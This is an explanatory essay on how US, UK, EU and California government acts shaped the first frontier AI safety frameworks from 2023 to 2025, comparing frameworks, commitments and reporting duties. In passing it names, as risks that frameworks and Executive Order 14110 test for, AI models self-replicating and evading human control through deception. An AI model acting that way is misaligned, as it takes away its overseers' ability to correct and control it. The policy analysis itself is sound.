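# How Regulation Shaped the First Frontier AI Safety Frameworks, 2023 to 2025

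## What the first frameworks were and how a rule could shape them

A frontier safety framework is a public document in which an AI developer states which severe risks it tests its most capable models for, and what it will do if a model reaches a set level of danger. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first one in September 2023. By December 2025, twelve developers had one, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Their titles vary; Anthropic's is called a Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's a Preparedness Framework. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that most frameworks concentrate on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, on advanced cyberattacks, and on models that act autonomously.

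Governments were drawing up rules for the same models at the same time, but up to February 2025 no law in force obliged a developer to publish a framework. Those duties came later. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) cites the code of practice under the EU's AI Act, whose signatories must supply a framework to the EU's AI Office, and SB 53, a 2025 California law. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) adds New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in 2027. So if regulation shaped the first frameworks, it did so before any law required them, and "rule" here has to include requests, pledges and bills that never passed.

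### What a framework contains

The general design comes from METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities and was called ARC Evals in 2023. METR advised Anthropic on the first framework. A week after that framework appeared, METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* set out the idea for everyone else, partly as a testbed for later regulation. "Scaling" means building more capable models, usually by training larger ones.

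METR says a good policy has five components. Limits are the observations about a model's abilities that would indicate that it is unsafe to keep scaling with present precautions. Protections are those precautions, and the policy should state which ones the developer is relying on. Evaluation is the testing that should catch warning signs before a model reaches a limit. Response is what the developer does, up to pausing development, if a model passes a limit before better protections are ready. Accountability covers how staff and outsiders can check that the developer is following the policy, and how the developer may change it.

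METR illustrates the design with a language model that could guide a would-be terrorist through the laboratory protocols for biological weapons. That ability is the limit, and the developer tests its models for it. If a model has it, the developer must ensure that no user, inside or outside the company, can get the model to give such help, and that security is strong enough to stop terrorists from stealing the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. If the developer cannot prevent the misuse, it does not deploy the model, even internally. If it cannot protect the weights, it secures them as well as it can and builds no further models with that ability until its security is strong enough.

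Holden Karnofsky, who helped to develop the idea in 2023, described its general form in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024): if a model has capability X, the developer must have mitigations Y in place or delay the model. The early frameworks applied this form quite differently. Anthropic defined a series of AI safety levels, modelled on laboratory biosafety levels, and specified security and deployment measures for each of the lower levels. OpenAI graded risk as low, medium, high or critical. It would deploy a model only if its score after safeguards was medium or below, and develop it further only if that score was high or below. Google DeepMind named "critical capability levels" but, as Karnofsky noted, would decide case by case which safeguards each level required.

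The differences persisted as more companies joined. In METR's December 2025 count, all twelve frameworks had deployment safeguards and some form of accountability, but only nine had capability thresholds and only eight had conditions for halting development. These differences matter for any claim about regulation because a rule can affect one component without affecting the others. It might add a reporting line to government but leave the limits unchanged, or it might change only the date of publication.

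### The frameworks and the government acts, by date

*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), a study of how frameworks change from version to version, gives the exact day of most of the releases. Three international AI summits took place in the same period, and *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (ITU, 2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency, lists their dates.

| Date | Framework | Government act |
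|---|---|---|
| 21 July 2023 | | White House announces voluntary commitments by AI companies |
| 19 September 2023 | Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy | |
| 30 October 2023 | | US president signs executive order on AI |
| 1–2 November 2023 | | UK hosts summit at Bletchley Park; US announces its AI Safety Institute |
| 8–9 December 2023 | | EU negotiators reach political agreement on the AI Act |
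| 18 December 2023 | OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (Beta) | |
| 7 February 2024 | | California senator introduces SB 1047 |
| 17 May 2024 | Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework | |
| 21 May 2024 | | UK and South Korea announce the Seoul commitments |
| July 2024 | Magic, AGI Readiness Policy | |
| 1 August 2024 | | EU AI Act enters into force |
| 29 August 2024 | | US AI Safety Institute announces testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI |
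| 29 September 2024 | | California governor vetoes SB 1047 |
| October 2024 | Anthropic, version 2.0 | |
| 20 January 2025 | | New US president revokes the 2023 executive order |
| 3–9 February 2025 | Meta (3rd), Microsoft (8th), Amazon (9th) | |
| 10–11 February 2025 | | France hosts summit in Paris |

### Ways a rule could act on a framework

A developer may anticipate a rule by writing its framework to fit the requirements it expects, so that complying takes little extra work when the rule arrives. It may also try to forestall a binding rule by adopting voluntary measures to make the rule less likely or weaker. Either motive produces a framework that appears before the rule, and one document can serve both, but the two motives would probably produce different texts. A developer that anticipates a rule has reason to match its requirements item by item. One that wants to forestall a rule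 needs only a document respectable enough to show to lawmakers, and has some reason to keep its commitments loose.

Codification is influence in the opposite direction, where a law adopts what voluntary frameworks already contain. Zhang and colleagues hold that this has happened in the EU, California and New York. Some of the people behind the frameworks wanted it to happen. Karnofsky, for example, listed prototyping future regulation among the main benefits of if-then commitments. A developer that expects lawmakers to borrow from existing practice also has a motive to publish early and so supply that practice. In that case, the framework and the expected law influence each other.

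A deadline can also determine when a framework appears, and perhaps whether it appears at all, while leaving nearly everything in it to the developer. The UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) recorded a promise by sixteen developers to publish a framework by the next summit, in France. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published theirs in the eight days before that summit opened. The Center for AI Policy's *Meta’s Frontier AI Framework* (2025), a comment from an American advocacy group, noted at the time that Meta had not released its framework entirely at its own discretion, because it had already promised to.

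### What would count as evidence

Four kinds of evidence bear on whether a rule influenced a framework: the order of events, shared wording, what the developers wrote, and differences between developers under different pressure.

The order of events is the easiest evidence to establish, but it proves the least. Between July 2023 and February 2025, governments never went four months without an act important enough for the table above. A framework published on a random day in that period would therefore have followed some government act fairly closely, whatever the reason for the framework. OpenAI's framework came out about ten days after the political agreement on the AI Act, but companies do not usually draft such a document in ten days.

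Companies can also act in anticipation of a rule or commitment, so a framework published first may still have been influenced by it. Google DeepMind published its framework four days before the Seoul commitments, but Semafor's *Google DeepMind launches new framework to assess the dangers of AI models* reported that the company would discuss it at the Seoul summit the following week. The summit probably influenced which week the company chose, and quite possibly nothing else.

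A common cause is even harder to exclude. Policymakers and developers were watching the same models improve and listening to some of the same people. METR's page on responsible scaling cites discussions of the idea by the UK's technology secretary and a California state senator, as well as by Anthropic. If a researcher's proposal reaches a minister and a company around the same time, the minister may speak first without having influenced the company. The order of events can still rule out some influences, since a framework cannot have copied a clause that nobody had yet drafted.

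Shared wording is better evidence if it is distinctive. Everyone in the field wrote about "red-teaming" (testing a model by trying to make it do harmful things), so finding the term in two documents doesn't show that one influenced the other. A clear example of influence comes from after the period. Zhu found that in its Frontier Compliance Framework, a separate document with versions from December 2025 onwards, Anthropic promises a changelog with justifications within thirty days of any material update, in language that follows California's statute almost word for word. The statute came first, and the matching thirty-day deadline could hardly be a coincidence.

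The same test can show codification. METR sets passages from the frameworks beside the matching clauses of SB 53 and the EU code. SB 53 requires large developers to describe the thresholds they use to decide whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, and allows thresholds with several tiers. Anthropic and OpenAI had both published such tiered thresholds in 2023. The law and these frameworks match more in structure than in phrasing, so both may have drawn on METR's own proposal.

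Developers' own statements are the most direct evidence, but they need the most careful reading. Anthropic says in the opening pages of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023) that its commitments are in the spirit of the framework that Paul Christiano and ARC Evals were developing, "as well as emerging government policy proposals" in the UK, EU and US. Anthropic therefore acknowledged both influences at the time of publication, but the passage does not name the proposals or show how much each influence mattered.

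Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, an account of its practices for the British government, is weaker evidence than it first appears that the government prompted Anthropic's policy. In it, Anthropic welcomes the government's advocacy of responsible capability scaling, agrees that such a protocol is key to managing the risks, says that it would like all frontier developers to adopt one, and continues: "This motivated the publication" of its policy. "This" more naturally refers to Anthropic's own opinion about what developers should do, which comes just before it, than to the government's advocacy. Anthropic was also writing for the government it was praising, which may have inclined it to credit the government's influence.

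Developers sometimes also count earlier work toward new promises. When OpenAI (2025) reported before the Paris summit on its progress with the pledges made at Bletchley and Seoul, it included its framework of December 2023, which is five months older than the Seoul pledge. This is reasonable evidence that OpenAI kept a promise, but it cannot show that the promise led to the framework.

Comparing developers comes closest to an experiment. If a rule matters, the developers it applies to should behave differently from the others. Whether a law applies often depends on training compute, the total amount of arithmetic used to produce a model. Compute is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps such as multiplying two numbers. The legal thresholds of 2023 and 2024 were 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP (a 1 followed by 25 or 26 zeros). Other rules apply to a company because it sells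 in a given market or has signed an agreement.

*A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) lists Magic, a start-up that builds coding models, as the fourth company to publish a framework, in July 2024. Magic was not among the sixteen developers that had made the Seoul promise in May, so a company could evidently publish a framework without having signed. The example is not conclusive, though, because Magic signed later and may already have had the pledge in mind when it published.

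The developers that did sign also produced very unequal frameworks. Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve frameworks available in 2025 against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere, a Canadian developer, scored lowest, at 8%; the median was 18%. Because all twelve companies made the same pledge, the pledge alone cannot explain the spread. This does not show that other regulation explains it, because the companies also differ in size, business and how seriously their founders take catastrophic risk, and twelve companies are too few to control for all of these differences.

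Following one developer over time removes part of the difficulty, since its convictions and business change more slowly than the law around it. If a rule was holding a commitment in place, the commitment should weaken when the rule is removed, and a new rule should strengthen the commitments it covers. Anthropic has the longest record. METR lists eight versions of its policy between September 2023 and May 2026, and a ninth, version 3.4, after that. Anthropic revised the policy in February 2026, a month after California's SB 53 took effect. Zhang and colleagues report that in this revision Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development when safety measures were inadequate, and cited collective action problems. SB 53 required the company to publish a framework and follow it, but this did not keep the pause commitment in the policy.

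## Government requests in 2023 and the first company frameworks

In July 2023 the White House obtained voluntary safety commitments from AI developers, and in September the British government asked companies to set out their safety policies before its November summit at Bletchley Park. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy on 19 September, and OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework on 18 December. Both companies had made the White House commitments before they published, and OpenAI had also responded to the British request.

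### The White House commitments

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) lists sixteen companies that signed the voluntary commitments. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed in July 2023. Eight more, including Nvidia, IBM and Cohere, signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024.

The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) contains eight commitments. The one most similar to the later frameworks is a promise to red-team major new models with help from independent experts. The companies agreed to give significant attention to five areas: biological, chemical and radiological weapons; cyberattacks; the use of tools, including control of physical systems; a model's capacity to copy itself; and societal risks such as bias. Their other promises included protecting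 unreleased model weights, sharing information about dangerous capabilities with governments and each other, and publishing a report on each significant new model.

In the July version, the promises that mentioned particular models applied only to models more powerful overall than those already released, such as GPT-4 and Claude 2. The companies agreed to test and to report, but they did not specify any test result that would require them to withhold a model.

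The White House described the commitments as only a first step towards binding obligations, and the companies intended to keep the commitments until regulation on substantially the same issues came into force. The companies therefore had good reason to expect laws on these issues, but little idea what the laws would require.

### What reappears in the frameworks

Much of the White House's list of tests reappears in the policy that Anthropic (2023) published and in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023).

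| Area on the White House list | Anthropic, September 2023 | OpenAI, December 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Biological, chemical and radiological weapons | Covered, with nuclear weapons added | A tracked category, with nuclear weapons added |
| Cyberattacks | Covered, with tests still to be developed | A tracked category |
| Tool use and control of physical systems | No separate category, but testers must try giving the model tools | No separate category, but tool use counts towards the weapons and cyber grades |
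| Self-replication | Covered; the warning sign is 50% success on a set of autonomy tasks | Part of the "model autonomy" category, at its highest grade |
| Bias and other societal risks | Left to other work | Bias left to other work, but persuasion added as a category |

The overlap is weaker evidence of government influence than it looks, because at least one signatory had run most of these tests before the White House asked for them. In an update for the Bletchley summit, OpenAI (2023) reported that outside testers had examined GPT-4 for weapons, cyber, tool-use and self-replication risks before its release. In July, the White House named GPT-4 as a model already on the market. The Alignment Research Center, then the parent body of ARC Evals, did the self-replication test. METR, formerly ARC Evals, equates the "self-replication" in the July commitments with what its researchers call autonomous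 replication and adaptation. The White House and the companies probably both drew on the same small group of researchers.

The rules on model weights are a much clearer case of borrowing. In July the companies agreed to treat unreleased weights as core intellectual property and guard them against cyberattack and insider threats. This included "limiting access to model weights to those whose job function requires it", a robust programme to detect insider threats, and a secure environment to reduce the risk of unsanctioned release. Anthropic's policy includes all three measures in nearly the same words, and Anthropic writes there that it is keeping to its commitments from earlier in the year. The companies may have helped write the July text, so the wording may not have come from government, but Anthropic did carry it from the commitments into its policy.

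Anthropic put the July commitments into the least demanding part of its policy. It placed its existing models at AI safety level 2 (ASL-2) and acknowledged that the deployment measures for that level overlap substantially with the commitments. The next level, ASL-3, is for models that would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse or show early signs of autonomous replication. At that level, Anthropic promised not to deploy a model if expert red-teamers found any meaningful risk of catastrophic misuse. In its announcement of the policy, Anthropic (2023) contrasted this promise with "merely a commitment to perform red-teaming", which fairly describes what it had signed in July.

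Besides testing models before release, Anthropic promised two things the White House had not requested. It would test models during training, after every fourfold increase in effective compute (training compute adjusted for better methods) and every three months, and it would pause training if a model came close to a level whose safeguards were not ready.

OpenAI described its framework as "one more way" of meeting the July commitments, and in the next sentence recognised other organisations for publishing responsible scaling policies, with a link to METR's page. Anthropic later reported similarly, in *The case for targeted regulation*, that its policy had generated much of the work it needed to meet the White House and Bletchley commitments. A framework was of some use to a company that had made such commitments, but they did not oblige it to write one.

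The timing of the other July signatories' frameworks also suggests that the White House commitments were not enough on their own to produce one. Google DeepMind published its framework ten months after Google signed. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon took more than eighteen months, by which time they had also made the Seoul promise.

### The British request

The British request came closer to asking for a framework. It covered nine areas of safety, the first of which was "responsible capability scaling", according to the UK Government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023). The UK Government's press release of 27 October, *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*, describes this as a company setting out in advance which risks it will monitor, whom it will notify if it finds them, and at what level of dangerous capability it would slow or pause its work. In a newspaper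 interview, *AI needs smoke alarm for safety, say ministers*, technology secretary Michelle Donelan compared the idea to a smoke alarm and said she expected some agreement with companies on it at the summit.

The same seven companies that had signed in Washington in July published replies. Responsible capability scaling predated the government's request, and the government noted in its press release that several companies were already putting it into practice. It also said that no one was required to adopt the processes on its list.

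The UK Parliament's *UK Artificial Intelligence Policy Update* (2023), a ministerial statement made on the day Anthropic published its policy, names Paul Christiano of the Alignment Research Center as a member of the advisory board of the government's Frontier AI Taskforce. METR, which advised Anthropic on its policy, credits Christiano with much of the intellectual content of responsible scaling policies. His work is an obvious explanation for the likeness between the British definition and Anthropic's policy, even if neither influenced the other. A California state senator also took up the idea in connection with SB 294, an outline bill from the same month.

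The British request probably did not start Anthropic's work, because the British government opened formal talks with developers on 4 September, fifteen days before the policy appeared. In *Dario Amodei's prepared remarks from the UK AI Safety Summit* (2023), Anthropic's chief executive recalls spending 10–20% of his time on the policy for three months and writing several drafts from scratch, while a co-founder spent half of theirs on it. If those months led up to publication, drafting began around the middle of June, about a month before the White House announced its commitments but perhaps after it began discussing them with the companies.

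Anthropic told the British government that "This motivated the publication" of its policy. "This" could refer to the government's advocacy of responsible capability scaling or to Anthropic's own wish that other developers follow.

If the claim refers to the advocacy, it can only be a narrow one. Anthropic had been drafting the document since June, so the government could hardly have prompted the company to write it, but could have prompted the company to publish it, or to publish it in September rather than later. A company can keep this kind of policy internal, but a government about to host a summit gives it a reason to publish.

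The rest of the reply points more towards Anthropic wanting other companies to follow its example. Anthropic says it is "unilaterally adopting" the protocols, and ends by hoping that adoption across the industry will create a "race to the top". It had expressed the same hope in its September announcement, which does not mention the British government. Much of the reply, including the summary of the safety levels, repeats that announcement almost word for word. Anthropic's *Our response to the UK Government's internal AI safety policy enquiries* also shows that the company sent its answers in a letter dated 5 October, more than two weeks after it published the policy.

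Britain is more likely to have influenced OpenAI's timing. OpenAI's update of 26 October closely followed the nine areas of the request, and its section on responsible capability scaling covered a Preparedness Framework that the company was still developing. OpenAI listed the risks it planned to track, which are the same four categories as in the December document, and promised that the framework would provide for a range of protective actions. In the same section, it described an existing board, run jointly with Microsoft, that approves the deployment of the most capable models, and said this board had some of the features people discuss in connection with responsible scaling policies.

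OpenAI seems to have been gathering whatever it had that fitted the British heading, and the request gave it an occasion to announce a framework that wasn't ready yet. It may well have been planning one anyway, since Anthropic had published its own five weeks before. OpenAI resisted the wording, explaining that it avoided the name "Responsible Scaling Policy" because capabilities can rise sharply without a significant increase in scale, for example through better algorithms.

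### What METR said the policies were for

METR's September 2023 post is the best available statement of what the people behind the design wanted. METR describes responsible scaling policies as a first step that safety-concerned labs could take themselves, rather than as something "designed for policymakers". It expects voluntary commitments to be insufficient and does not intend the policies to replace regulation, "now or in the future". Taken at face value, this counts against the view that the policies were designed to fit or prevent regulation.

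However, METR revised that paragraph to its current wording on 26 October, a month after it published the post and a week before the Bletchley summit. METR explains in a footnote that readers had worried people would think it was offering the policies as a good substitute for regulation, or conditional pauses as a good substitute for an immediate global pause. A copy on the Effective Altruism Forum, *ARC Evals responsible scaling practices*, appears to preserve the earlier wording. In the corresponding paragraph there, METR calls the policies "one of the most promising paths forward" for reducing the risk of catastrophe, looks forward to evaluations that "aren't unduly burdensome", and does not mention regulation.

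METR was therefore answering critics when it wrote the disclaimer, which makes it weaker evidence of what the designers intended over the summer than a disclaimer written in September would be. During the same dispute, Christiano wrote in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* that voluntary policies were no substitute for regulation, and Amodei said the same at Bletchley. There is no reason to think any of them were insincere, but none of these statements predates the objection.

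The critics feared that a government that sees companies policing themselves may decide to do less. The edit shows that METR thought this fear worth answering within weeks of the first framework. It does not show that Anthropic or any other developer was trying to forestall government action.

Elsewhere in the post METR gives regulation a larger role. It hoped that more than one developer would adopt a reasonably strong policy within a few months, and that outsiders would then compare and criticise the policies while the companies learned from running the tests. It hoped that standards and law could then draw on the tested practices and the people who had carried them out. METR expected outsiders to demand higher standards than developers had set for themselves, and did not want regulators simply to copy the companies.

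METR could write for labs first and still plan from the start for its work to be codified. It was trying to write working material that future rules could use, not to match the clauses of an expected rule, since there were hardly any to match.

METR also saw that voluntary policies could not stop some developers from racing ahead while more cautious ones slowed down. It suggested an escape clause under which a developer that judged its rivals' scaling unacceptably dangerous could, in some scenarios, continue its own, but only after exhausting other remedies, "including advocating intensively for regulatory action". The developer would also have to tell its staff, its board and the authorities that its scaling was no longer safe.

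### How far companies kept the July commitments

The White House created no mechanism for checking whether companies kept their commitments, and only the commitment on public reporting required them to publish anything about it. Wang and colleagues looked for evidence that companies had kept them in what the companies themselves had published by 31 December 2024. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each an excerpt from the original text. Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on about 76%, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion.

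The average company satisfied 53% of the indicators. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, followed by Anthropic at 80%, Google at 77% and Microsoft at 73%. Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, scored 13%. The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69% and those that signed in September averaged 45%, although Inflection, one of the July group, scored 37%. Both groups had more than fifteen months to publish something, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the July group scored higher because its practices fitted the commitments better. If so, compliance was highest among companies that were already doing much of what the White House asked.

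The signatories averaged 35% on red-teaming. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had published evidence of tests in all the risk areas on the White House's list, and they were also the only signatories with a framework in 2023. This is weak evidence that a framework makes a company keep its promises. The researchers counted safety frameworks among the documents they searched, so a company with a framework had more material to show, and both companies had begun testing for some of these dangers before they wrote theirs.

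The companies scored lowest on weight security. Wang and colleagues give the average as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another, because Palantir has zero in their text and full marks in their detailed results. On either figure, at least ten of the sixteen companies scored zero. Anthropic had copied all three weight-security measures into its policy in 2023, but it got credit for only two because the researchers did not find enough public evidence that only staff who needed access to the weights had it.

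A company could score zero in this study and still have kept its promise, because it may have good reasons to keep its security arrangements private. High scores can also mislead. Most companies got full marks for watermarking, often because they make no image or audio models and so had nothing to watermark. The researchers' automated searches also went back to the start of 2023, so a company could earn credit for things it was doing before it signed. The scores therefore measure how well a company's published practices match the commitments, not how much the commitments changed those practices. Wang and colleagues recommend that future signatories report what they did differently because of their promises, which the White House had not asked companies to do.

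## The 2023 US executive order's reporting duties

On 30 October 2023 President Joe Biden signed *Executive Order 14110* (2023), which required companies to report to the government some of what they had volunteered in July. Most of the order directs federal agencies, but section 4.2 gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring information from AI developers.

A president needs authority from Congress to impose reporting duties on private companies. Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the president direct industrial production for national defence and demand information from companies.

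### Who had to report, and what

The reporting duty applied to companies developing, or showing an intent to develop, "potential dual-use foundation models". Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster also had to report its location and total computing power.

Developers owed the government three kinds of information:

- **Training.** They had to describe current and planned work on such models, including how they protected the training process against sophisticated physical and cyber threats.
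- **Model weights.** They had to report who owned and possessed the weights, and how they guarded them.
- **Red-teaming.** They had to hand over test results and describe what they had done to meet safety objectives, such as changes that improved those results.

The red-team tests were to follow guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Until NIST wrote it, developers had to report results on four subjects: help for non-state actors seeking biological weapons, the discovery and exploitation of software vulnerabilities, the use of software or tools to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication.

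This interim duty covered only "any red-team testing that the company has conducted", so a company that had never tested a model for self-replication had nothing to report about it. The order also did not require developers to set capability thresholds, decide in advance what they would do if a model reached one, or publish anything, so a developer could comply fully without a frontier safety framework.

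### The definition and the interim triggers

The order defines a dual-use foundation model as one that is trained on broad data, generally by self-supervision (learning to predict parts of the data without human labels), has at least tens of billions of parameters, and is useful in a wide range of contexts. It must also perform well, or be easily modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health.

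Biden's order lists three examples of such tasks: making it substantially easier for non-experts to obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; enabling powerful cyberattacks by automatically finding and exploiting vulnerabilities; and evading human control through deception or obfuscation. A model with these abilities counts even if its developer adds safeguards to prevent their use.

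A developer can hardly know before training whether a model will meet this definition, but the interim thresholds were easier to check in advance. Until the Commerce Department set its own conditions, the duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences such as DNA. How well training compute indicates danger is disputed.

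A computing cluster had to be reported if its machines were in a single data centre, were linked at more than 100 gigabits per second, and had a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations per second. At full theoretical speed, such a cluster would take 10^6 seconds, or about eleven and a half days, to perform the 10^26 operations that made a model reportable. Real training runs are slower, but the government would still learn about machines capable of producing a reportable model within weeks.

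### From a single survey to a proposed rule

Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo announced the first requests for information at a Stanford Hoover Institution event. The requests would cover models trained with large amounts of computing power and the companies' safety testing, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *White House Announces New Rules Requiring Tech Companies to Inform Government* (2024). The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls and surveys of defence industries, issued a mandatory survey on 26 January 2024, two days before the deadline. The White House then confirmed that it had met all the order's 90-day targets, according to Government Executive's *Agencies are on track with AI executive order deadlines, White House says* (2024).

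In October 2024 the Department of Commerce reported that developers of the most powerful systems had notified it of their red-team results, their plans to train powerful models and their large computing clusters. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security treats companies' answers to its survey as confidential, so it is hard for outsiders to tell whether the survey changed anything inside the companies.

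BIS described the survey as a pilot. On 11 September 2024, it proposed a permanent rule with quarterly reporting (Federal Register, 2024). A company would notify BIS by email if it was conducting a training run above 10^26 operations or acquiring a large cluster, or planned to do either within six months. BIS would reply with questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer them. It would have 14 days to complete an incomplete answer and seven to clarify an unclear one. A company with no further activity to report would have to confirm this for seven quarters in a row before it could stop reporting.

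The proposed questions covered the order's three kinds of information and added any other information about the models' safety and reliability, or about activities or risks that raised national security concerns. BIS listed this addition among section 4.2's requirements, but the section contains no such item. The addition would have let BIS ask whether a company had a framework and was following it, which nothing in the order's list clearly allowed.

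BIS also proposed to raise the networking speed threshold for clusters to 300 gigabits per second, drop the condition that the machines share a data centre, and cover biological models in a separate survey. It estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds. It also noted that training all or virtually all models then in use had taken fewer than 10^26 operations, so the duty in 2024 mainly concerned models that companies were still planning.

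The comment period closed on 11 October 2024, and BIS had not finalized the rule when Donald Trump returned to office. Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025 through Executive Order 14148 (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The order that called for the reporting duties had lasted less than fifteen months.

### What the frameworks could have taken from the order

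Anthropic published its policy six weeks before Biden signed the order. It may have expected some kind of order, because the White House had announced in July that it was preparing one, but there is no sign that Anthropic knew what the reporting clauses would contain. OpenAI published its framework seven weeks after the order, but it had already listed the framework's four risk categories on 26 October, four days before the signing.

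| Subject in the order | Before the order | OpenAI, December 2023 | Google DeepMind, May 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | July commitments; Anthropic's policy | Part of a wider weapons category | Biosecurity |
| Software vulnerabilities and exploits | July commitments; Anthropic's policy | Cybersecurity | Cybersecurity |
| Use of tools to influence events | July commitments | Counts towards the weapons and cyber grades | No separate domain |
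| Self-replication | July commitments; Anthropic's policy | Highest grade of model autonomy | Autonomy |
| Evading human control by deception | No separate category in Anthropic's policy | No separate category | No separate domain |
| Protection of model weights | July commitments; Anthropic's policy | Tighter security for high-risk models | Graded security levels |

The four subjects on which developers had to report test results are the first four in the July commitments, in the same sequence. The order omits only societal risks such as bias. In July, companies had also promised to consider how their systems might lower barriers to obtaining weapons, and the order repeats this idea. Officials most likely reused the July list. If so, this is an early case of codification, in which the government required companies to disclose the results of tests they had already agreed to run.

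OpenAI and Google had both signed the July commitments, so they did not need the order to make them think about these dangers or about protecting model weights. The order also could not have been the source of how they organised that protection. OpenAI promised to harden its security once a model's risk before safeguards reached "high", and Google DeepMind set out levels of security to match against its critical capability levels. The order required developers to tell the government what protections they had, but it set no minimum and did not link stronger security to more dangerous abilities. METR's proposal and Anthropic's policy had already made that link.

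A few features of later frameworks could owe something to the order. Google DeepMind's threshold for helping amateurs with biological weapons covers models that significantly enable a "non-expert", a word also used in the order's definition of a dual-use foundation model. But both the word and the concern were common, and in September 2023 METR had already used the example of a would-be terrorist needing laboratory guidance. OpenAI's practice of grading a model before and after safeguards would also suit a company that had to report both its test results and its mitigations. But OpenAI had already compared early and release versions of GPT-4 in March 2023, so it did not need to get the idea from the order.

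Anthropic's October 2024 revision is a better candidate. In it, Anthropic promised to notify a US government body if a model needed stronger protection than the ASL-2 standard. The 2023 policy had no equivalent promise, and by then BIS had surveyed the industry and proposed its quarterly reporting rule. Anthropic had also signed a testing agreement with the US AI Safety Institute that August, which could explain the promise just as well. In either case, the promise did not change how Anthropic judged danger.

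The companies' frameworks omitted parts of the order, which is the clearest sign that its influence was weak. Neither OpenAI nor Google DeepMind's first framework had a category for deception that lets a model evade human control, the most distinctive item in Biden's definition because the July list had nothing like it. Google DeepMind added a section on deceptive alignment, the risk of a model deliberately undermining human control, in February 2025, about two weeks after Trump revoked the order. None of the three companies used 10^26 operations as the threshold for its safeguards, either.

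Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published their first frameworks within three weeks of the order's revocation, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind kept theirs. This is further evidence that the frameworks did not depend on the order, although the Seoul promise still gave companies a reason to publish. The reporting duty may have had more effect on work that outsiders cannot see. A company that expects officials to ask for its test results has a reason to keep better records and perhaps to test more carefully, but any evidence of this would be in the confidential survey answers.

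### Legal authority and burden

Critics objected that Biden had used the wrong law. At a budget hearing in June 2024, Representative Jay Obernolte told Raimondo that Congress had intended the Defense Production Act to secure supplies in wartime. Raimondo replied that the act had also been used in other areas, such as semiconductors, according to the Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *Rep. Obernolte Questions Secretary Raimondo on Abuse of the DPA* (2024). The foundation, an advocacy group opposed to the reporting duties, did not accept this as a defence.

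*Executive Orders on AI* (Mehra, 2025), written for the Mercatus Center at George Mason University, argued that the Defense Production Act exists to make critical goods available for national defence. Presidents had used it to expand mining during the Korean War, build military stockpiles and speed up the production of Covid-19 vaccines. Mehra argued that Biden was instead using it to collect disclosures about dangers that had not yet appeared, and about social harms with no direct connection to defence.

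BIS had made its own legal case four months earlier, in the proposed rule. It cited the Act, which lets the president obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", including for studies of whether American industry can support the national defence. BIS argued that frontier models belong in such a study because makers of military aircraft, satellites and cybersecurity software already use AI and will need the most capable models to keep up with foreign rivals. The government therefore needs to know which companies can build these models, whether the models behave reliably, whether an enemy could disable or steal them, and what adversaries could do with them. Red-team results are relevant to most of these questions.

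This case holds up fairly well against Mehra's point about social harms. Mehra quotes the aims of the reporting duties from the order's opening sections, which discuss fraud, discrimination and the labelling of AI content. Section 4.2 has the narrower aim of ensuring the continuous availability of safe, reliable and effective AI, including for national defence and critical infrastructure. Mehra also accepts that Biden could plausibly have based the disclosure duties on the Act's power to gather information.

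BIS has a weaker legal basis for the permanent rule. The Act allows the president to gather information necessary or appropriate to administering the Act. A single industry survey easily fits that description, but quarterly reports with open-ended questions about safety look more like supervising an industry than studying it. Trump revoked the order before any court ruled on the question.

The reporting required little staff time for companies of this size. BIS estimated a total of 5,000 hours a year for all respondents, or about 333 hours for each of 15 companies, which is roughly eight weeks of one employee's time. BIS also argued that a regular schedule would help companies plan, and offered a simple notice for those with nothing new to report.

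The risk of leaks was probably the more serious drawback. Companies would have had to send the government their training plans and details of how they protected their model weights, which is information a thief would want. BIS acknowledged that the material was extremely sensitive, promised the Act's confidentiality protections, and asked for advice on how to collect and store it.

### The voluntary approach since June 2026

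Trump's Executive Order 14409, signed on 2 June 2026, addresses frontier models mainly as a cybersecurity problem. It directs agencies to develop a classified test of models' cyber abilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners.

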